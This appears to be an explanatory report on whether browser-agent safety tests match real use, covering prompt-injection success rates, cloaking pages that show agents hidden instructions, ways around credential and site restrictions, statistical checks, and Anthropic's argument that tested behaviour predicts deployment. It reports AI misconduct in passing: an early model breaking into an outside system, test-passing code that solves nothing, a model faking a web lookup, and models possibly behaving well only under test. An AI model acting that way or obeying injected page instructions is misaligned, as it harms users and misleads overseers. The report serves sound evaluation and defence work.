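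Some harms also depend on how people react. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns in simulated social networks, the normal version refused, but a version with reduced safety training scored close to the maximum. Anthropic called that score inconclusive, partly because Claude simulated the targets, which might not react as people would.

### How testers calculate an attack success rate

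In a prompt injection test, the agent gets a harmless task involving a page or file that contains an attacker's instructions. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a private file to an outside address. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the two figures can differ greatly. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, or 2.6 percent, and these came from ten scenarios, or 9.1 percent of the scenarios.

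The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. VentureBeat reported that a single try succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in a GUI test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in 86 percent of cases after ten tries and practically always after 200. The actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6 percent, because some scenarios were easy to attack and in others every attack failed.

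A customer of a booking agent is unlikely to face 200 versions of an attack while booking one trip, but an attacker can send a single version to many customers. Anthropic gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that could mislead every agent that summarizes it. Because successful attacks cluster in particular scenarios, one that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many other customers' agents in the same product.

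The choice of attacks can change the result even if the model stays the same. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks that people submitted in public competitions. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. By September, the version of the benchmark in Anthropic's report had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 percent. The new test also passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do, so the added attacks may not explain the whole increase.

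The agent's tools and task also matter. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that the model was vulnerable when it used a GUI. *Mind the Web* (2025) found that attacks disguised as useful information for the task were very effective when the task was open-ended and the agent planned its own actions. An agent told to book a specified flight has less reason to follow a page's suggestions than one asked to plan a weekend in Lisbon. Benchmark tasks are precisely worded, so they may understate the risk.

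Stored data can add risks that an empty test account doesn't have. Browser Use can give the model a placeholder instead of a password, then insert the real password just before the agent types it. This keeps the password out of the model's input, but Mudryi and colleagues still found a way for a malicious page to obtain credentials. They also found a way around the check on which websites the agent could use. A test without saved passwords can measure whether the model follows a malicious instruction, but not whether the software would then release the password.

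### Rates for Anthropic's browser products

When Anthropic released its Chrome extension more widely in 2025, after a research preview, it tested the extension against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports an attack success rate of 1 percent, which it describes as a meaningful risk, and says the problem is not solved.

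For a newer browser test in the September 2026 card, Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its products. The attacks appeared in screenshots or page text, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model would always encounter them. It compared the model alone with "auto mode", which adds one safeguard that checks incoming content for injected instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions before the browser carries them out.

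| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all of them were in low-severity scenarios. Claude Cowork always checks incoming content, so the condition without safeguards doesn't exist there, and the auto mode column is the better guide for customers who use that mode.

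The drop from 1 percent in 2025 to zero in 2026 does not by itself show progress, because the tests used different attackers. The 2025 attacker adapted its methods. In 2026, Anthropic tested the newer models with attacks that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7. The card warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security. An attacker who could practice against Fable 5.1 in auto mode might succeed sometimes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

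Anthropic's models resisted attacks much better than most others on Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and GUI computer use. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent. The Claude models had their standard filters switched on, and Anthropic did not know which safeguards the other companies' models had. Fable 5.1's rate was higher, at 4.1 percent, in the GUI scenarios, which are the closest to browsing.

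### How often agents meet an attack

These rates all assume that the agent has encountered an attack. A customer's risk is the chance of encountering one multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If one booking in 10,000 took the agent to a page with an attack as effective as those in Anthropic's browser test, a million bookings would include about 100 attacks. An agent that obeyed attacks as often as Fable 5.1 did without safeguards would obey two or three of them. If one booking in 100 included such an attack, the agent would obey about 264.

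Data on real attacks could supply the missing number, but demonstrations by researchers can't. Mudryi and colleagues published a working attack on widely used software, which proves that the weakness was real but not that criminals exploited it. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from contestants who knew they were attacking AI agents. Ordinary attackers may be less skilled, and many malicious instructions on the web may be old or aimed at other systems.

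Searching the web for malicious pages would give a minimum, since an attacker can hide a page from the search.

### Attacks that only agents see

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a malicious form of cloaking, in which a website could use bot detection to attack AI agents. The site examines each visitor and shows a harmless page to people and known security scanners. If the visitor appears to be an AI agent, the site sends a different page with instructions for the agent. The user may never find out, because the agent can still complete its original task, and anyone who checks the address later sees the harmless page.

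Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website with software documentation. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a page with instructions to prove their identity using a secret stored on the user's computer. He tried the attack in Cursor, a programming tool, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it worked with all three. He doesn't report how many times he ran it, Cursor isn't an ordinary browser agent, and the models were from 2025, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work now.

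A live site will show a cloaked attack to a test harness only if the harness looks like the visitors the attacker wants. For three hypothetical attackers, the table compares an unsigned headless test on a rented server with the same agent running in a customer's Chrome.

| How the malicious site chooses its targets | Headless test | Customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an automation framework or a data-center address | Receives the attack | May receive the harmless page |
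| Agent-like typing from a home address | Receives the harmless page | Receives the attack |
| A signature that identifies a popular commercial agent | Receives the harmless page | Receives the attack if the agent signs its requests |

Many of the signs that Zychlinski lists, such as data-center addresses and unusual screen sizes, are more typical of a test harness than of an extension in somebody's own browser. A careless attacker might therefore target agents in a test harness but miss those that customers use. A careful attacker would avoid targeting visitors from data-center addresses, since security companies use them too, and would want agents with access to real accounts. Zychlinski notes that some companies publish how to recognize their agents, which attackers can use as well. Signed requests could have the same drawback, because a malicious site could identify an agent from the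 same signature that helps an airline admit it.

Zychlinski suggests that security companies could send out scanners that imitate different visitors, or decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site asks them for secrets. He also suggests that agents vary their browser settings to be harder to recognize, although that would conflict with websites' efforts to identify them.

On a simulated site, the testers show the agent the attack directly, so cloaking isn't an obstacle. Such a test can measure how the agent responds to a hidden page, but not how many customers would be shown one.

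### Which way the errors run

A safety test is too lenient if it makes an agent look safer than it is in use, and too harsh if it makes the agent look more dangerous.

| Difference between test and use | Likely error in the test |
|---|---|
| No product safeguards | Too harsh |
| Attacker practices on the test scenarios and gets hundreds of tries | Too harsh |
| Fixed attacks that don't adapt to the agent | Too lenient |
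| Malicious requests asked only once and directly | Too lenient |
| No saved passwords, cards or private messages | Too lenient |
| Broken pages that stop the agent before it can do harm | Too lenient |
| Obviously invented names | Too harsh if the agent treats the harm as harmless practice, too lenient if it behaves better under test |
| No cloaked pages | Too lenient about exposure to attacks |

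Several of these differences usually occur together, and they don't reliably cancel out. Anthropic's coding tests show how large the errors can be. Gray Swan attacked Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios with an automated attacker and with a stronger version that had trained longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker was tested with and without probes, the safeguard that checks incoming content for injected instructions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting.

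| Attacker | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Stronger version | 90.93% | 18.21% |

If the stronger attacker and the probes represent real use, the real rate is 18.21 percent. A test with the earlier attacker and no probes would give 2.68 percent, because the weaker attacker lowers the rate more than the missing probes raise it. A test with the stronger attacker and no probes would give 90.93 percent, about five times the real rate. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful because it trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

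The ranking of models also changed with the attacker. Without probes, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable than Opus 5 to the earlier attacker (9.26 against 2.68 percent) but less vulnerable to the stronger one (56.87 against 90.93 percent).

A product's system prompt can greatly change how a model responds to one kind of request and have almost no effect on another. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 percent of the time without a system prompt and 94 percent of the time with the one from Anthropic's chat product. In long conversations about elections, it responded appropriately 90 percent of the time without the prompt and 88 percent with it. These were chat tests, but results from a browser harness that omits the product's system prompt could likewise be misleading for some kinds of request and not others.

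Some safeguards make a product less safe in one respect. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content is triggered, Anthropic's products pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In the browser test without injection safeguards, Opus 4.8 therefore handled roughly 120 attempts (about 11 percent), and 20 of them succeeded, about one in six. Of the roughly 920 attempts where no older model took over, 8 succeeded, less than 1 percent. The attacks that triggered the filter may have been more effective to begin with, and the older model did no worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic found that the older models also answered some harmful requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A test of the newest model alone would miss these failures, even if it used the same browser and websites as the customer.

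## How can a harness be checked against real use?

A tester can check a harness by giving one agent the same tasks twice, once in the harness and once under conditions closer to real use, and comparing the results task by task. A paired experiment keeps the model, its instructions, the tasks and the scoring the same and changes one layer at a time, whereas most published comparisons changed several at once.

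### Changing one layer at a time

For the flight booking, the experiment could have four steps.

| Layer | Change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Headless to headed | Browser program, window size, fonts, machine |
| Network | Data-center address to home address | Machine, country, browser settings |
| Website | Simulated copy to live site | Task, starting page, judge |
| Account | New account to one with months of use | Website, task, payment options |

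Playwright uses different browser builds for headless and headed modes by default, so the tester has to choose the same build for both. To change only the network, the tester can keep the browser on the server and send its traffic through a home connection. When comparing the copy of the website with the real one, the tester has to use the same judge model to score both, because the real airline's database can't be searched. The tester can also check the judge's scores on the copy against the copy's database to learn how often the judge is wrong.

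*AdvSim2Real* (2026) shows how easily a comparison can include unintended differences. The project trained web agents in a "world model", which imitates websites, and then ran 150 of the same tasks in a browser. The starting pages, instructions and step limits were also the same. But the two settings differed in how the software read the agent's actions, what the agent saw and how the runs were graded, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

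Some effects appear only when two layers change together. Suppose the airline blocks any visitor that uses a headless browser or a data-center address. Running the browser with a visible window on the server doesn't help, and neither does moving the headless browser to a home address, because each change leaves the other trigger in place. A tester who tried only these two changes would conclude that neither the browser nor the network matters. The tester would find the mistake by starting from the customer's setup and changing one layer back toward the harness, since either change would then cause a block.

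On live sites, many pairs will be incomplete. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that builds working copies of real websites, reports that in its experiments bot detection blocked about 38 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and website changes had made 22 percent of WebVoyager tasks outdated. The tester should count such tasks separately. To find out whether the agent or the site caused a failure, the tester can keep the task the same and vary the site, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues do with merchants. An agent that books a flight on four airlines' sites and fails on a fifth has probably met an obstacle specific to that site.

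### McNemar's test on 200 tasks

In an invented example, an agent attempts 200 tasks once in the harness and once in a real browser.

| | Succeeds in real browser | Fails in real browser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in harness | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Fails in harness | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The success rate is 70 percent in the harness and 60 percent in the real browser. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 tasks on which the two settings disagree. If the setting made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly. They split 30 to 10, and the test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

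(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

A statistic of 10 or more would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points. If the tester treated the paired results as two separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence.

The tester can also use the pairing to decide which runs to examine. Of the 30 tasks that succeeded only in the harness, 18 may have failed in the real browser because a page was blocked and 12 because the agent misread a calendar, and these problems need different fixes. The 10 tasks that succeeded only in the real browser might reveal faults in the harness.

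A result from Xie and colleagues illustrates the test. They trained a model on WebAnything's copied sites, and its score on REAL rose by 9.9 points. Of 91 tasks, the trained model completed 15 that the original model had failed, and failed 6 that the original had completed. With only 21 disagreements, the usual formula gives a p-value just under 0.05, but an exact calculation gives 0.08, so the gain could still be luck.

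### How much the results vary by chance

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this by running six coding-agent setups ten times each on the same benchmark. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and many papers claim improvements of that size from single runs. Browser agents on live sites probably vary more, since the websites change too.

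The tester can measure this variation by running the harness twice on the same tasks and comparing the results. Suppose the two headless runs disagree on 24 of the 200 tasks, 13 one way and 11 the other. Chance could then account for more than half of the 40 disagreements between the harness and the real browser. But chance disagreements should split about evenly, so they don't explain a split of 30 to 10.

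McNemar's test doesn't account for a disturbance that affects a whole run. If the airline's site was slow on the afternoon of the real-browser run, many tasks may have failed together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison of single runs reliable, because the test describes only those two runs, not how the methods would differ in others. In one of its examples, a lead of 0.054 later fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero. The remedy is to run both settings on several days, alternating between them.

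Pairing runs of the same task across the two modes can reduce the number of runs needed to detect a small effect. Detecting a drop from 80 to 78 percent takes 6,500 runs in each mode with separate samples, but only about 800 pairs if paired runs disagree on 4 percent of tasks. If they disagree on 20 percent, it takes about 3,900 pairs. Tasks with stable results are therefore the most useful for testing whether headless mode matters.

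### What a clean safety result supports

If the booking agent never pays without approval in 300 independent test runs, we can be 95 percent confident that it would do so in less than about 1 percent of bookings like those in the test. This uses the rule that the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* runs without an unapproved payment.

That limit assumes that the 300 runs are independent and that the judge detects every violation. Thirty tasks repeated ten times each do not meet the first assumption. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the runs give only 30 independent results, and the limit is almost 10 percent. If the judge detects 80 percent of violations, the limit for 300 independent runs rises from 1 to 1.25 percent.

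Real use will also include conditions that the test left out, such as saved cards or hostile pages. If 10 percent of real bookings are unlike anything in the test, the test provides no information about them, and the agent could violate the rule in all of them. The upper limit for all bookings is then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9 percent. More runs of the same test would hardly reduce this limit.

| Clean runs | Limit for tested conditions | Limit if 10% of use is untested | Limit if 1% of use is untested |
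|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The worst case is very unlikely, since an agent that behaves well in 300 varied bookings will rarely misbehave in every booking of another kind. But the tester needs evidence to assume a lower figure, and the most direct evidence is a smaller test of the missing conditions. If 60 runs with saved cards and hostile pages represent the missing 10 percent and are also clean, the overall limit falls to about 1.7 percent. This calculation uses a stricter 97.5 percent limit for each group, so that both hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. These 60 runs reduce the overall limit far more than 29,700 additional runs of the original kind would.

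Usage records can show whether the untested share is 10 percent or closer to 1. A technical control can also justify a tighter limit. If the product's software won't send a payment until the customer confirms it, the agent can't pay without approval, even on an unfamiliar page, as long as the control works. The tester then has to attack the control itself, because controls can fail too. Mudryi and colleagues, for example, got around a browser agent's restriction on websites.

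### Anthropic's argument that testing resembles deployment

A developer may instead argue from experience that its models behave in real use much as they do in tests. Anthropic made this argument in its February 2026 risk report, which mainly considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organizations that use it.

Anthropic's argument starts with earlier models, whose behavior it says did not change in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, use by its staff, ordinary outside use and high-stakes outside use. It bases this on monitoring and user reports. Even if behavior changed only where Anthropic doesn't monitor, the company would expect the people affected to report a significant fraction of the most serious incidents.

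Anthropic concludes that its tests were reasonably comprehensive, because problems that appeared in use had generally appeared in testing too, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. It also concludes, with less confidence, that Opus 4.6 probably isn't behaving well only while being tested. A model that did so should act differently once it is confident that it is in real use, and Anthropic saw no such difference in the similar Opus 4.5. The company acknowledges that this evidence alone can't rule out a model that consistently evades detection.

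This is reasonable evidence about common, visible failures. If a booking agent with millions of users often bought tickets for the wrong day, people would soon complain. The evidence is weaker for failures that are rare or go unnoticed, and the same report describes gaps in the monitoring. For more than 90 percent of Anthropic's employees, a supervising model checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. If the sample was random and covered exactly 10 percent, a behavior would have to occur 22 times to have a 90 percent chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

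The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read automated summaries and about 20 full records. In small pilot tests, the supervisor caught 91 to 100 percent of staged attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter this way. Both the monitoring and the pilot tests covered programming, not browsing.

Later events also count against the assumption that serious incidents come to light. When Anthropic published its argument in February, it didn't know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system the month before. It found the case in its own files in August, while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, rather than hearing about it from the organization whose system the model had entered. Similarly, the Philadelphia police didn't know about the false murder tip until Anthropic told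 them.

Both cases show that people affected by an agent's actions may not notice them or know whom to tell. At the time, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records after the fact, according to an August post by the company. A customer might likewise not notice that a page had tricked a booking agent into sending away their passport number, because they would still get the ticket. Because both cases happened in tests, they don't show that models behave differently in deployment.

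*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The argument also depends on the new model resembling its predecessors and on its users asking for similar things. A company that has sold a chatbot for years and now launches a browser agent has little relevant experience.

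### Predicting behavior from usage records

A developer with records of real use can make the comparison more exact. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that people had had with one OpenAI model and replaced the last answer in each with one written by a newer model. They used another model to check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After OpenAI released the newer model, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with it. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results.

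The method predicted the direction of large changes well. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

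The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web search tool to do arithmetic and acts as if it had looked something up. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To test whether outdated user requests were the cause, they gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own release, and the large errors remained. These errors came mainly from differences between the simulation's software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a browser harness, this suggests checking the software around the agent before blaming the choice of tasks.

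Using real conversations also made the test hard to recognize as a test. The researchers had a model judge whether each record came from an evaluation. It flagged 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of records from each traditional test.

An agent's next step usually depends on a reply from another system, which a saved record may not contain. Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex, by having a second model invent the tools' replies. At first, a judge comparing a real and an invented continuation mistook the invented one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original record, the code as it was at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about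 what guessing would produce.

A similar test could have a browser agent continue a customer's saved session from the page of search results. The saved pages would be enough if the agent made the same choices as in the original session. If it clicked a different flight, the simulator would have to invent the next page, and nobody has shown that invented pages work as well as invented replies to code commands.

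Privacy limits which sessions a developer can use. The ChatGPT records came only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Browser sessions are harder to anonymize because the pages show names, addresses, card details and other people's messages. Replacing all of these with invented details could introduce signs of a test that real records don't have.

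Old records also can't show how people will use an agent with new abilities. If the previous agent always failed at trips with several stops, customers probably stopped asking for them, so the records contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

A simulation can also miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million, and reviewers may miss a failure that does appear. The researchers assumed that their review would reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of answers. The simple calculation for zero events in the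 same sample would give a limit nearly seven times lower.

Outside researchers don't have these records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A public collection of browser sessions, shared with consent and checked against private records, would be more useful to outside testers than more chats.

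### Safer routes to realism

Live tests can harm people who never agreed to take part, so testers have looked for realism elsewhere, most simply by making better copies of real websites. Xie and colleagues used WebAnything to copy 244 websites. They recorded an average model cost of $2.63 per site for a subset of 84. To check how faithful the copies were, they had three people compare 14 pages from five of the original websites with copies made by WebAnything and *WebHarbor*. The reviewers didn't know which tool had made which copy.

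| | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the original overall | 12 pages | 0 pages (2 ties) |
| No visible difference relevant to an agent | 12 pages | 0 pages |
| Minor differences | 2 pages | 8 pages |
| Severe differences | 0 pages | 6 pages |
| Planned interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

WebAnything's copies looked much more like the originals, but WebHarbor's passed more of the tests of searching, filling in forms and saving changes. A copied airline page could therefore look perfect in a screenshot and still fail when the agent uses it. In WebAnything's first copy of the travel site Ctrip, logging in, searching for destinations and saving a draft booking all failed. WebAnything repaired these faults after a separate checking program found them.

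The audit was small and used saved pages, some with display faults. When Xie and colleagues tried to compare copies with current websites, 8 of the 12 planned pages either blocked them or showed a login or public page that didn't match the copy. They also didn't measure whether an agent succeeds equally often on a copy and its original. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the gap between copied and real websites is much smaller than the equivalent gap in robotics, but the "real" sites in its experiment were simulated sites from WebArena. Testing an agent on the same harmless tasks on both a copy and its original, such as finding the cheapest morning flight without booking it, would provide better evidence. Copying also requires permission, because a public page may contain protected text, images and branding.

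Testers can also put their own website on the public internet. Wang and colleagues did this with a booking site, and Gundelach and colleagues cite a study that sent traffic from 20 bot services to a "honey site" built to study them. The site's owner can turn commercial bot detection on or off, change the layout for half the visits and check the database afterward, all without sending a false booking to an outside business. But the site can't reproduce a customer's five-year-old account with a real airline, and an agent may notice that the airline doesn't exist.

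A test can combine parts of both approaches by changing real pages before they reach the agent. Cherep and colleagues describe software that intercepts a website and alters one detail, such as a price or a rating. They report that agents in a shopping test were far more sensitive to such details than people were. The same technique could add a pop-up or an injected instruction to an otherwise genuine page. The test could also block the final request, as ClawBench does, to prevent a purchase.

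A website's owner could solve problems that outsiders can't. An airline that agreed to a test could provide old accounts, cancel the test bookings and report what its database recorded. The tester could then score the agent the same way on the copy and the live site. The airline could also tell the tester which visits its bot detection flagged. Owners who agree may be friendlier to agents than those who refuse, so testers would still need to check the results against ordinary sites.

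The last option is to treat early release as part of the test. Anthropic normally gives a new model to its employees first, usually for days or weeks before it becomes their widely used default, and they report odd behavior. Employees know what to look for, but they aren't typical customers. A booking agent could only search at first, then book with a person confirming every step, and later spend small amounts by itself. The company needs to decide in advance what failure rate it can accept at each stage. Three hundred bookings without a failure would support moving on if it can accept a rate of up to 1 percent, but not if it needs one below 0.1 percent. Staged release limits the number of people harmed, but early customers still bear some risk, so they should know they are taking part in a test.

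Someone also has to be able to stop any test that can reach outside systems. In August 2026, Anthropic began asking its outside evaluators to continuously monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during hacking tests, and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

### What a test report should disclose

Readers need to know the test conditions to judge how far a result applies to real use. The 81 web-measurement papers that Gundelach and colleagues examined met an average of 2.4 of seven reporting criteria related to bot detection, and none met all seven. Only 20 percent fully documented how the browser identified itself, and 90 percent omitted how fast it sent requests. These papers weren't about AI agents, but a report on a browser-agent test needs the same details and several more.

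| Part of the test | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Browser | Program and version, headless or headed, window size, scale factor |
| Network | Type and country of the address, request headers, speed of requests, any disguise |
| Website | Simulated or live, dates, excluded sites, number of blocked visits |
| Account | Age, history, saved passwords and cards |
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools, product safeguards |
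| Human supervision | Whether a person could answer, approve or stop the agent |
| Scoring | Database check or judge, and how often the judge agrees with people |
| Repetition | Runs per task, variation between runs, and all four counts in a paired comparison |
| Evaluation awareness | How the tester looked for it, and what happened to the runs that showed it |
| Safety | Number of independent tasks, violations the judge might miss, conditions left out |

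Anthropic notes that the importance of a worrying test record depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. A clean record needs the same two checks, and a report that describes the test conditions helps readers make them more than one that says only that the agent passed a safety evaluation. For example, a customer with a saved credit card would have a reason to ask for another test if the report said that the agent made no unauthorized payments in 300 independent bookings on copied sites, with new accounts and no hostile pages.
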